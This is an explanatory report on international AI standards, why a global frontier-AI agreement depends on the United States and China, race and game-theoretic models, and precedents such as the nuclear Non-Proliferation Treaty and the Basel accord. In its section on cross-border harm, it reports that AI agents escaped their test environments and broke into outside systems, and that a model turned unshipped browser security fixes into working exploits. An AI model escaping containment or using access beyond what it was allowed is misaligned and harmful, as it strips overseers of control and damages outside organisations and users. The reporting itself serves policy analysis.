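# International AI standards and US-China cooperation

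## What an international AI standard is and how one takes effect

An international AI standard is a rule, method or commitment on artificial intelligence that several countries adopt, whether or not it is legally binding. The term covers both treaties between governments and technical guides to testing a chatbot. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2026), a study of how AI rules in different places might fit together, cites one count of more than 600 non-binding AI programmes and another of more than 1,400 AI standards from just four standards bodies. It is much harder to say how many of them have changed what any AI developer does.

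Many of these texts concern frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The United States and China have the strongest developers of such models, so a frontier standard that excludes either country misses much of what it is meant to cover. Most definitions of the frontier shift as models improve. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from a China-based body with Chinese and foreign contributors, sets no fixed threshold of size or computing power. A frontier model can also be open-weight, meaning that anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy can run or alter it, and the developer cannot recall it.

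### The four main forms

A treaty creates legal duties between states. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. The Council of Europe (2026) describes it as the first legally binding international treaty on making AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It does not bind anyone yet because it needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe member states, to enter into force. The Dutch government's Treaty Database, under *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, listed 21 signatories in October 2026, including the United States but not China. Only the EU had ratified it. States can also use a treaty to found an institution. The World Internet Conference reports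 that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai in July 2026 to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, an intergovernmental body.

Soft law consists of declarations, principles and codes that states endorse without legal obligation. The standard example is the AI Principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy economies. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) counts 47 adherents to the principles and notes that the G20 has also endorsed them. According to the same paper, one use of soft law is to provide a venue where a state unwilling to legislate "can appear to govern".

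Technical standards are detailed specifications issued by a standards body such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national bodies vote on the text. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, sets requirements for an "AI management system", roughly the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI. Any company that develops or uses AI can adopt the standard, but adoption is voluntary unless a law requires it by referring to the standard (known as incorporation by reference) or a customer makes it a term of a contract.

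The last form is shared testing practice, in which public institutes agree how to measure what a model can do. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which grew out of the national AI safety institutes, has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and the EU, but not China. It completed its first guidance, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), in July 2026, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI). The guidance advises outside testers to state exactly what they are measuring, check that a model has not already seen the questions in training, and score every model by the same criteria. Testers may still vary the prompts, because a prompt that suits a model badly gives a poor idea of what that model can do.

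### From a text to changed conduct

A good deal has to happen between the first talks and a developer acting differently. The chain has six links:

1. Governments agree what the problem is.
2. Negotiators draft words that fix who must do what, to which systems, and when.
3. Participants adopt the text by signature, by vote or by not objecting. A treaty also needs ratification, in which each state formally consents to the duties.
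4. Each country puts the text into effect at home, through a law, a regulator with staff or a purchasing rule, and companies change their own procedures.
5. Someone verifies compliance, which means checking whether a party does what it promised by means that do not rest on its word alone.
6. A breach has consequences, such as a fine, loss of market access, sanctions or at least embarrassment.

Treaties tend to stall at adoption, as the Council of Europe's has. Those that are adopted must then be verified, which is harder for AI than for most subjects. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that states may refuse to hold back their own AI development if they cannot trust rivals to do the same, because one-sided restraint would put them at a strategic disadvantage. Many of the ideal technical methods for verification do not yet exist. Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in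 *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that access, such as letting inspectors walk through data centres, can often make up for this. The obstacle then becomes political, because a government must agree to admit the inspectors. The Council of Europe's convention does not require such access. Each party reports on its own measures within two years and periodically after that, each appoints its own oversight body, and parties settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

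Soft law, by contrast, is easy to adopt because endorsing it requires little, but it is hard to implement domestically. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries on public evidence up to the end of August 2026. About two-thirds had reasonably stable arrangements for setting standards, but only about a quarter had them for reporting incidents and about a fifth for controlling how developers deploy AI. The World Internet Conference warns against reading the sample as a ranking, and public documents will not show everything a government does. Still, there is a wide gap between writing rules and applying them, and an unenforced declaration does not narrow it.

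Technical standards also fail at domestic implementation when no law or contract requires them. Less obviously, they can fail when a company holds a valid certificate for a standard that does not cover the relevant risks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) explains that certification to ISO/IEC 42001 cannot substitute for the quality-management standard being drafted under the EU's AI Act, because the ISO standard addresses risk to the organisation that uses it, while the European draft addresses risk to people outside that organisation.

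The weakness of shared testing practice is that test results have no agreed consequences. The network's guidance does not cover how to interpret results, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), or tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. So its members have agreed on how to run one family of tests, but not on what score should stop a release.

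Even a ratified and verified treaty has limited force against a great power. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines NATO members and China agreeing to cap the computing power used to train AI. Finke argues that unless the signatories could halt one another's development by technical means, their main reason to comply would be to protect their reputations. A state can also leave, and the earlier arms and environmental agreements Finke surveyed mainly set out how it may do so before the treaty has achieved its goal. Some, such as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, require the departing state to name the extraordinary events that justify its exit. North Korea announced its withdrawal from that treaty, but the United Nations does not recognise the withdrawal as legitimate.

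### What consensus means

Many international bodies adopt texts by consensus, which means that no participant formally objects. This is weaker than unanimity, where everyone votes in favour. A government that dislikes a text may stay silent because objecting would lose it goodwill, or because it does not expect the text to have any effect. Since any participant can block a text by objecting, drafters look for wording that everyone will accept, and the surest choice is wording that each side can interpret differently.

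Article 3 of the Council of Europe's convention uses such wording, and its signatories have taken on different duties under it. Every party must address the risks from private companies' AI, but may do so either by applying the convention's principles to those companies or by taking "other appropriate measures". The EU and Norway, which both signed, declared that they would apply the principles, while Ukraine, also a signatory, chose other measures.

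Agreement among technical experts can be just as partial. In February 2026 the testing network announced common ground on automated evaluations, and AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* listed both the points agreed and the questions still open. By July three member institutes had each written separately about such questions, including how much information testers should publish. That question is important because nobody can check a test whose details stay private. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, described the February agreement as a preliminary consensus that reflected much of its own institute's work, and said the institute would keep advocating for US interests.

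### Risk and employment

A standard may deal with the risks of AI or with its effects on work. Risk standards cover misuse, such as fraud, cyberattacks or help with making weapons; accidents, such as a system failing in a hospital or power grid; and loss of human control over highly autonomous systems. Employment standards cover displacement, in which people lose jobs or paid work because AI does the task instead. They also cover job quality, training, and management by algorithm, in which software assigns, rates or disciplines workers.

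AI risks that develop at different speeds call for different instruments. The World Internet Conference sorts risks by how urgent they are, how far the damage could spread and how hard it would be to repair. Where harm could come fast and be hard to reverse, it wants evaluations before deployment, with danger thresholds set in advance. Such evaluations could not predict how many bookkeepers will lose their jobs over the following five years. But effects on employment build up slowly and leave more time to intervene, so the conference recommends tracking them by occupation and population group and adjusting training and job-transition support as evidence comes in.

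A frontier risk standard applies mainly to a small number of developers, while an employment standard has to reach governments and a vast number of employers. States already have a separate tradition of labour conventions for that purpose. The Council of Europe's convention mentions employment only in its preamble, in a clause that encourages parties to consider wider impacts.

Mixing the two can also damage an agreement that would otherwise work. Finke notes that states might sign the same limit on AI development for different reasons, such as fear of human extinction or of unemployment. They would then disagree about when it was safe to lift the limit.

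### One commitment through the whole chain

One of the simplest possible AI standards is "Test a frontier model before release." A version of it already exists in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text.

The signers agreed that frontier models may pose severe risks but did not list those risks. The commitments are more specific. Companies promise to assess a model's risks before deploying it and to set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable. They also promise not to develop or deploy a model if they cannot keep its risks below those thresholds. But each company sets its own thresholds, with outside input. The text also does not define deployment, so it is unclear whether a company must assess a model's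 risks before its own staff start using it.

Companies adopted the commitments quickly. Sixteen signed at the outset, including most of the leading American developers and China's Zhipu, and the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records that others joined by February 2025. Governments promised less than the companies did. In their declaration from the same summit, reproduced in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they merely "note" the companies' commitments.

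Each signer was to publish a safety framework by the next summit, in France, but implementation was patchy. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counts twenty signers and twelve published policies. Ten of the twelve companies in METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* were among the original sixteen signers; Zhipu was not on the list when METR compiled it. National law could fill the gap, and the EU's AI Act partly does; it has placed obligations on general-purpose models since August 2025. The Council of Europe's convention contains a similar but binding commitment, under which parties must require testing before first use "where appropriate". The convention exempts national security and, for the most part, research on systems not yet available for use.

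Verification is even weaker. The Seoul text mentions independent evaluators only "as appropriate", so outsiders may have nothing but the company's account of its own tests. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored sixteen companies on earlier pledges to the US government and gave only five credit for reporting safety evaluations. It recommends that future commitments include clear definitions and a way for the public to verify them. Even honest testing can mislead, because a dangerous model can pass if testers do not draw out its full ability.

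The Seoul text sets no penalty for a breach, and a company may change its approach if it explains the change publicly. If testing misses a danger, the developer's options depend on how it released the model. It can restrict or switch off a model that runs on its own servers. Once other people have downloaded an open-weight model, the developer can't recall their copies, so the test before release is its last chance to stop the danger.

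## Why a global agreement depends on the United States and China

The case for putting the United States and China at the centre of any global AI agreement has three premises: the two countries account for most of the world's frontier AI, harm from a model made in one country can reach others, and a country that accepts a burdensome rule alone may lose ground to a rival that does not. Where all three hold, a rule needs both countries, and neither would want to sign it without the other. But the premises hold much better for some risks and rules than for others.

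### How concentrated frontier AI is

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* lists 50 notable AI models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Britain, France, Canada and Hong Kong. The United States and China therefore account for about five in six of the 95 models in the underlying database, which comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI models and chips. The "notable" category is broader than frontier models, since a model can qualify on citations alone, and a model with authors in two countries can count for both. In *Where frontier AI compute is concentrated*, Poleg added up the estimated computing power used to train models in the same database and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of it.

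Computing power is split much more unevenly between them. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs and production data that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. The US share of new capacity rose to 78% in the first half of 2026, according to a Taiwanese news report by 何 (2026), *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*. The same report puts China's share of the world's AI chips at about 18% by number, but many are weaker models. Smuggling makes any Chinese figure uncertain. In Epoch AI's middle estimate, chips smuggled through 2025 would make up roughly a third of China's total computing power. Estimates of the American lead range from about seven to one in Dan Wang's *America and China*, published by Freedom Frequency, to nine to one in Parrack (2026), *Can the US Afford to Pace the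 Frontier?*.

Investment is even more lopsided. According to news accounts of the Stanford survey, private AI investment in the United States was $285.9 billion in 2025 (MeriTalk), 23 times the Chinese amount (The Next Web, 2026), which would be about $12 billion. These figures exclude state funding, which matters more in China, so the real gap is probably smaller.

Chinese developers are only months behind the leading US developers. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on an index from Artificial Analysis, an independent tester. On 3 December 2026 the leading US model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 337, a level that an earlier Claude model had reached 93 days before. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind the frontier. These figures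 cover only publicly available models, so the labs' private models may be further ahead.

Other measures show a wider gap. Wang estimates that American labs lead Chinese ones by six to nine months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that open-weight models lagged by an average of four months in the first part of 2026, but by six to seven months in cyber capability, which matters more for a risk standard than a general score does. The gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* found open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions and four to six months behind on tests with public ones, possibly because developers can train on public questions.

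A purely American standard would not cover most of the problem, even though the United States has most of the chips and money, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones. If a dangerous capability appears first in an American model, a Chinese open-weight model may well have it within a year.

### Harm that crosses borders

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments. As Parrack recounts, they broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and took over a German software wiki to use as a message board. They also got into a non-public portal for Australian Medicare statistics and a parks app in New South Wales. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations of misaligned agent activity. A German or Australian rule that bound only domestic developers would not have prevented any of this.

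Open-weight models make misuse across borders even easier. Epoch AI tested GLM-5.3 from Z.ai, the Chinese company that signed the Seoul commitments as Zhipu. The testers gave the model security fixes that Firefox's makers had published but not yet shipped to users, and it turned them into working one-click attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 can try this from any country, and Firefox has users worldwide.

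The harms that matter most to the argument are larger than these and have not happened. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (ABC News, 2026), analysts say that human extinction or AI-assisted terrorism would hurt both powers, but they disagree about how likely such a catastrophe is. Many other AI harms stay within one country. If a hospital's diagnostic system fails, most of the victims are that hospital's patients, and the government responsible for the hospital can act on its own. The premise is strong for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but weak for most other risks.

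### What restraint costs the country that goes first

American leaders often cite China as a reason not to slow down AI development. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "Whoever wins with AI wins", ABC News reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that their belief in AI's competitive value makes aggressive joint action very difficult.

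Yet Amodei gave that warning while announcing a precautionary slowdown, and Sam Altman scaled back development at OpenAI the same month. Both acted without waiting for a promise from China. So competitive pressure does not rule out restraint by one side, at least for a while and if the company thinks it can absorb the losses.

Parrack argues that the United States could tolerate a good deal of "pacing", which means running frontier research below full speed while continuing to deploy AI. Pacing might add little delay overall, because accidents also cause delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months. The United States would also keep its lead in computing power. Parrack estimates that a leading American lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of its Chinese counterpart, which may allow research about 1.9 times as fast at equal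 capability. But Parrack concedes that the United States could quickly lose much of its lead if China can steal a model's weights or learn its secrets from its outputs.

The United States and China compete on more than general AI benchmarks. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* describes Chinese developers as competing on other kinds of progress, partly because of constraints on their industry. A rule that makes an American lab lose its lead on general benchmarks may set a Chinese company back much less, or in a different way.

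How much of its lead a country loses by adopting a safety rule also depends on the rule. If the rival keeps its pace, a test that delays each release by two weeks would use up less than a sixth of a 93-day lead, while a six-month pause would use up all of it. Much of the disagreement over whether a country can adopt safety rules without losing its lead comes from people having different rules in mind.

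### A two-country game

The following game uses invented numbers to illustrate how harm and competition interact. Two countries each decide whether to keep a safety standard or skip it. A country loses *c* by keeping the standard. If only one country skips it, that country gains an advantage *a* and its rival loses the same amount. If both skip it, the advantages cancel out. Each country that skips it also causes harm *h* to both countries.

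With *a* = 4 and *c* = 1, the payoffs for countries A and B are as follows.

| Choice | General payoffs (A; B) | *h* = 3 | *h* = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep | −*c*; −*c* | −1; −1 | −1; −1 |
| A skips, B keeps | *a* − *h*; −*c* − *a* − *h* | 1; −8 | −2; −11 |
| A keeps, B skips | −*c* − *a* − *h*; *a* − *h* | −8; 1 | −11; −2 |
| Both skip | −2*h*; −2*h* | −6; −6 | −12; −12 |

When *h* = 3, A does better by skipping the standard whether B keeps it (1 instead of −1) or skips it (−6 instead of −8). B faces the same choice, so both skip and end up with −6, although both could have had −1 by keeping the standard. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best choice leads to a result that is worse for both.

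At *h* = 6 the choice reverses. If B keeps the standard, A gets −1 by keeping it and −2 by skipping it. If B skips it, A gets −11 by keeping it and −12 by skipping it. Both countries keep the standard without a treaty, because a country that skipped it would harm itself more than it gained.

A country gains by skipping the standard when *h* is less than *a* + *c*, which is 5 here. Both countries are worse off if they both skip it than if they both keep it when 2*h* is greater than *c*, which here means *h* is above 0.5. They therefore need an enforceable agreement when *h* is between 0.5 and 5. Below 0.5, they are better off without the standard. Above 5, each does better by keeping it anyway, so they need no agreement. Parrack in effect argues that *a* and *c* are both smaller for the United States than most people assume, which would lower the threshold of 5.

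A government's choice depends on the harm it expects, *h*, which is the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would cause. Suppose the damage would be 40. A government that sees a 7.5% chance of disaster has *h* = 3 and will skip, while one that sees a 15% chance has *h* = 6 and will keep. Two governments can thus agree on how bad a disaster would be and still make opposite choices, so shared evidence about risk is valuable even when it comes with no obligations.

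The game assumes that harm adds up, which is doubtful for a catastrophe that can happen only once. Suppose the first country to skip causes harm of 6 and the second adds only 3. If B keeps, A does better by keeping too (−1 rather than −2). If B skips, A does better by skipping (−9 rather than −11). Each country now wants to do whatever the other does, so they need good evidence of each other's actions more than they need penalties, and getting that evidence requires verification.

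### What formal race models add

In the best-known model of this kind, from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first transformative AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates the model, in which each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, calculated as capability minus safety, wins. If the winner's carelessness causes a disaster, every team is left with nothing.

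In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, a team that cuts safety raises its chance of winning and pushes its rivals to cut theirs. More teams and more enmity between them can both increase the danger, especially when risk-taking matters more than skill. Information can increase it too, because teams that know one another's capabilities have more reason to skimp on safety. The United States and China therefore have a reason to be selective about what they share, since telling a rival how capable an AI system is may speed up the race. The model does not include information about accidents, so it gives no reason to withhold warnings.

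Recent papers reach different conclusions about whether restraint can be in a state's own interest. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) treats the AI arms race as a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a state's security equals its own capability minus its rival's, weighted by how intense the rivalry is. Pausing alone therefore always makes a state less secure, and both states reduce safety to the minimum. But the formula omits the damage an unsafe system would do to the state that built it, which is like setting *h* to zero in the game above. This makes the result close to an assumption.

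*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the catastrophe in its model, and its players still race and deploy early "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". The two-country game can produce a similar result if the second country to skip adds no harm. A country that expects its rival to skip will then suffer the disaster either way, so it may as well skip too and gain the advantage. Mutual skipping can therefore persist at any value of *h*, but only if each side believes that it cannot stop or discourage the other.

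*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues against that belief. It accepts that advocates of racing describe a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that they overestimate the benefits of winning, underestimate the risks of moving fast and ignore how racing affects the rival. If one country's racing makes its rival more likely to race, the rival's choice is not fixed, which changes the comparison between racing and not racing.

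Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, show how both camps could be right under different conditions. In their model two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all economically relevant domains, or to pause. Racing carries a 15% chance of catastrophe, a figure they draw from surveys of researchers. The result depends mainly on the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage and the cost of losing control:

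- When the cost of catastrophe is very high, both states pause willingly.
- When fear of the rival outweighs fear of catastrophe, both race. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- In a middle zone each prefers a joint pause but fears that the other will exploit it, as in the modified game above.
- When one state is well ahead, it may pause while the laggard races on in the hope of overtaking.

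Roussel and colleagues think the room for a joint pause is limited but growing, as more people come to see loss of control as a serious danger. Their model is hard to apply to the two powers because it treats computing power, research progress and national wealth as a single gap. The United States is far ahead in computing power, and on that measure the risk is that China races on while America pauses. But the two countries' AI models have similar scores, and on that measure the risk is that both race.

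*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which considers how features built into AI chips could support treaties, models two blocs that may enter an agreement and later break it. In this model, an agreement is more stable when the first bloc to defect gains little extra chance of winning, and when the agreement greatly reduces the chance of catastrophe. Negotiators should therefore look for rules that have both effects.

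### Who has to take part: Barrett's distinction

The game has only two players, but a real agreement may need many more, depending on the kind of problem it addresses. The economist Scott Barrett sorted global problems along these lines in *Why Cooperate?* (2007), and three of his categories matter here.

Progress on some problems depends on countries' combined effort. His example is cutting greenhouse gases, where a tonne cut in any country has the same effect and one country can make up for another's shortfall. Research on AI safety is similar. The United States and China matter because they can contribute most, but a British or Canadian result is just as useful, and the work can go on without either power.

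Solving other problems depends on the weakest participant. A disease is not eradicated until every country has stopped it spreading. Similarly, if one developer in one country publishes the weights of a dangerous model, the caution of all the others does little to prevent the harm. An agreement between the United States and China is not enough for these problems, because every country able to produce such a model has to take part.

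A third set of problems calls for mutual restraint, where countries must agree on what not to do. Barrett's example is not using nuclear weapons. Capping frontier training and withholding a model above a danger threshold are problems of this kind, because each power will hold back only if it expects the other to. A deal between the United States and China achieves the most on these problems, because countries that could not build such a model have nothing to restrain.

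An AI rule can move from one category to another as more countries become able to build the models it covers. While only American and Chinese companies can build a model with a particular dangerous ability, keeping it out of circulation depends on restraint by those two governments. Once a dozen countries can build one, success depends on the country with the weakest controls.

### What great powers can impose: Drezner's account

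The political scientist Daniel Drezner's *All Politics Is Global* (2007) offers an explanation of why other countries would follow a rule written by the powerful, which Barrett's categories do not explain. Drezner defines a great power as a government with a very large internal market. Foreign companies accept its rules because they want to sell there, and their own governments find it easier to adopt those rules than to resist. Drezner argues that when the great powers agree, they can use rewards and pressure to get other countries to comply, and that when they disagree, no international organisation can make up for the lack of agreement. He derives four possible outcomes from two questions.

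| | Other countries broadly share the great powers' preferences | Many other countries do not |
|---|---|---|
| **Great powers agree** | Harmonised standards: one rule, widely applied | Club standards: the great powers write the rule in a small forum and press others to adopt it |
| **Great powers disagree** | Rival standards: each power recruits allies for its own rule | Sham standards: a text that everyone can sign and nobody enforces |

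Drezner based his theory on market access, and his great powers were the United States and the European Union, not China. The EU can still use its market to set conditions for selling AI to Europeans. But in AI, power also comes from control over developers, which the United States and China have. That control matters for anything that happens before a product goes on sale, such as training or internal use. A theory based on market access applies less well to models that are given away or never sold.

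The bottom row is the most useful for AI. A broad declaration can be a sham standard in Drezner's sense even if many countries sign it, so the number of signatories is poor evidence that the great powers agree. A coalition without China may lead to rival standards if China gathers its own supporters. Different AI issues can fall into different boxes, since the United States and China may agree about weapons and disagree about censorship.

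### Are the two powers necessary?

A global agreement on frontier training and release depends mostly on the United States and China, because they make nearly all the relevant models and each is close enough to the other that its absence would matter. An agreement that only one of them keeps can still be worth having. In the game with *h* = 3, a third country that suffers the same harm from each power that skips the standard would lose 6 if both skip it, 3 if only one does, and nothing if both keep it. Third countries should therefore welcome restraint by either power, but a power that keeps the standard alone has reason to object because its payoff is −8.

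Agreements on issues other than frontier AI depend much less on the United States and China. Like-minded countries can agree on how to label AI-generated video or how to audit software that decides on loans, and can enforce those rules on anyone who operates in their territory. Agreements on employment also depend less on the two countries, because governments regulate their own employers, though competition between countries still plays a part.

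### Are they sufficient?

Drezner held that great-power agreement is enough to produce effective global rules. A serious objection in the case of AI is that the United States and China do not control everyone who can produce or run a capable model. Developers elsewhere could continue while the two powers held back, and the pause would help them catch up. Extra teams increase the danger in the model of Armstrong and colleagues. Open-weight models already in circulation would also stay outside any deal. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware match the performance of frontier models within a year or less.

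The leading open-weight models also come from the United States and China. A joint rule on release would bind Moonshot, Z.ai and Amazon before they publish the weights of their next models. Other producers remain small. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, part of a scenario project, assumes that by 2031 China will own about 15% of global AI computing power, Europe about 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States about 11%. That would leave the two powers with about 84%. They could also use their position in the supply chain. Nvidia, an American company, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to Stanford HAI, and the United States already restricts where advanced chips may go.

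This reply holds for the next year or two but weakens with time. A capability that takes a giant data centre today may soon need far less computing power, and smugglers get around chip controls. Epoch AI estimates that they brought China the equivalent of between 290,000 and 1.6 million Nvidia H100 chips through 2025. The two powers would also need Taiwan's cooperation to control supply, because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip. A two-power deal would mainly provide time to patch software, prepare defences and bring in other producers. A six-month delay would help a lot against a model that can attack unpatched browsers, but it would not be enough for a capability that would still be catastrophic in ten years.

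### Do they have to move first?

This is the least secure of the three claims. Other countries can write definitions, develop tests and work out inspection methods before the United States and China agree on anything, as the EU has done with its rules for general-purpose models and the testing network has done with its guidance. Such work makes a later agreement easier to draft, but it does not give either power a reason to sign.

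An early move by the United States and China could encourage other countries to follow. When the United States proposed a mechanism for notifying China of AI incidents, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called the two countries "the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers in the world". Sedensky (2026) reported in *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* that George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, said the mechanism sets a precedent that others may follow. Chen was making a prediction, and earlier cases in nuclear arms, climate and banking offer better evidence of whether other countries do follow.

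How the United States and China should time their commitments depends on which game they are in. In the modified game, where each side wants to match the other, A can safely go first if B can see that A has kept the standard, because B's best reply is then to keep it too. In the prisoner's dilemma, B's best reply is to skip the standard, which leaves A with a payoff of −8. A government that is unsure which game it is in will want both sides to commit at the same time, or in steps small enough that a betrayal at any one of them would do little harm.

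## Earlier cases in which a two-power deal became a global rule

Agreements between two countries did much to produce at least four global rules: the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, the standard for bank capital, the phase-down of a family of refrigerant gases, and the Paris climate agreement. These cases make two-power deals look more likely to become global rules than they are, because people remember the deals that spread. The 1972 treaty limiting US and Soviet defences against ballistic missiles did not spread, because other countries had few such defences to limit, and the United States left it in 2002. Hotlines also need only the two states they connect.

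### Nuclear weapons

By 1967 five countries had nuclear weapons, and American officials feared many more would follow. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* quotes an earlier estimate by Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary, of eight new nuclear powers by 1973, including Sweden, Australia and Japan.

The superpowers already had a place to negotiate, the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee in Geneva, which they had set up by bilateral agreement in 1961, according to an official history from the US State Department. On 24 August 1967 they each gave the committee an identical draft treaty. Under the drafts, countries with nuclear weapons would not transfer them or help others to make them, and countries without them would not make or acquire them. The United Nations' *Disarmament and Related Matters* records that the drafts left the article on inspections blank because the superpowers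 had not agreed on a formula.

President Johnson (1967), in *Statement by the President on the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee's Draft Treaty*, said the issue was whether countries would stop a bad situation from getting worse, not "whether some have nuclear weapons while others do not". Countries without nuclear weapons cared about both. Sweden wanted inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) to visit the nuclear powers' civil sites too, at least gradually. Mexico wanted the promises on disarmament and peaceful technology moved from the preamble into the binding articles. Romania and Egypt asked for security guarantees.

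They got some of this. The final treaty commits its parties to negotiate on disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology, but it requires inspections only in countries without nuclear weapons. The security guarantees went into a separate and weaker Security Council resolution.

Getting the text adopted took a procedural workaround. According to the US State Department's *Telegram From the Mission in Geneva to the Department of State*, the Soviet co-chairman, Roshchin, acknowledged that the committee could not endorse a treaty without unanimity but saw no problem in having the co-chairmen report the text to the UN General Assembly anyway. The Assembly, which votes by majority, commended it in June 1968 by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The treaty took effect in 1970 and now has about 190 parties.

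France had boycotted the committee and China was not a member. Neither joined the treaty until 1992, so it began without two of the five nuclear powers. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and all three built the bomb, as did North Korea. Nine countries have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than McNamara feared. The treaty only partly explains this, because American protection also gave allies such as Japan and West Germany a reason not to build their own weapons.

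The parties extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995, but they now struggle to agree on anything further. In *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, Goodman (2026) describes a conference that deadlocked over Iran, as the 2015 and 2022 conferences had over other regional issues. In *The fault lines that persist six months on*, Khotcholava (2026) finds continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the main parts of the original bargain. The treaty's obligations still apply when a review conference fails.

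### Bank capital

A bank's capital is, roughly, its owners' money, which absorbs losses before depositors do. In the 1980s the US Congress wanted American banks to hold more capital. The banks objected that they were already losing business to Japanese rivals, and Congress made the higher requirements depend on an international agreement, according to the Cato Institute's *Dilemmas of International Financial Regulation*. American AI developers express the same fear of being restrained when their Chinese rivals are not.

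In January 1987 the American regulators and the Bank of England published a common method for assessing bank capital. The Bank of England's *Agreed proposal of the United States Federal Banking Supervisory Authorities* (1987) weights each asset by its risk. An ordinary company loan counts in full, and a short-term claim on another bank counts at 25%, so a bank with $100 million of each has $125 million of weighted assets. Supervisors then compare the bank's capital with that total.

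Japan had seven of the world's ten largest banks, and they needed to keep their access to London and New York. Its finance ministry objected that the method left out the unrealised gains on shares that Japanese banks held. After months of bargaining, the ministry won the right to count 45% of those gains. The Basel Committee, which the central banks of the Group of Ten rich economies had founded in 1974, released the full accord in July 1988. The accord set minimum capital at 8% of weighted assets by the end of 1992.

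*Redistributive Cooperation* (Oatley and Nabors 1998) argues that the accord offered no joint gains, and that the United States used its market power to shift income from Japanese to American banks. That is probably too simple, since Japan's finance ministry had been trying to tighten its own rules and found the foreign pressure useful. But the concession to Japan backfired when Japanese share prices halved after 1989 and much of the capital that the banks had counted disappeared.

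Most of the countries that later adopted the Basel rules had no part in writing them and no duty to follow them. *The International Politics of Harmonization* (Simmons 2001) cites a 1994 survey of 129 countries in which all had capital requirements and 92% reported a Basel-like method. Simmons attributes this mainly to market pressure, because banks from a country with looser rules looked less safe to the banks they dealt with. Rules against money laundering spread much more slowly, because a country with lax rules attracts business from people who want to avoid strict ones. To spread those rules, rich countries had to set up a special body to inspect governments and embarrass those that fell behind.

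AI rules could follow either pattern. If customers prefer models that have passed a recognised test, developers everywhere have a reason to have their models tested. A limit on training is more like a rule against money laundering, because a country that ignores the limit may attract developers who want to avoid it.

The Basel accord has lasted nearly four decades through two major revisions, although the United States is late in applying the latest. US regulators withdrew their 2023 proposal and issued a new one in March 2026 (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). The new proposal has no deadline (Bautzer and Wilkes, *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026).

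Basel is an imperfect precedent for Washington and Beijing because the United States and Britain were allies. Japan, the rival they had to bring in, depended on their markets and on American military protection. China depends much less on the United States.

### Refrigerants

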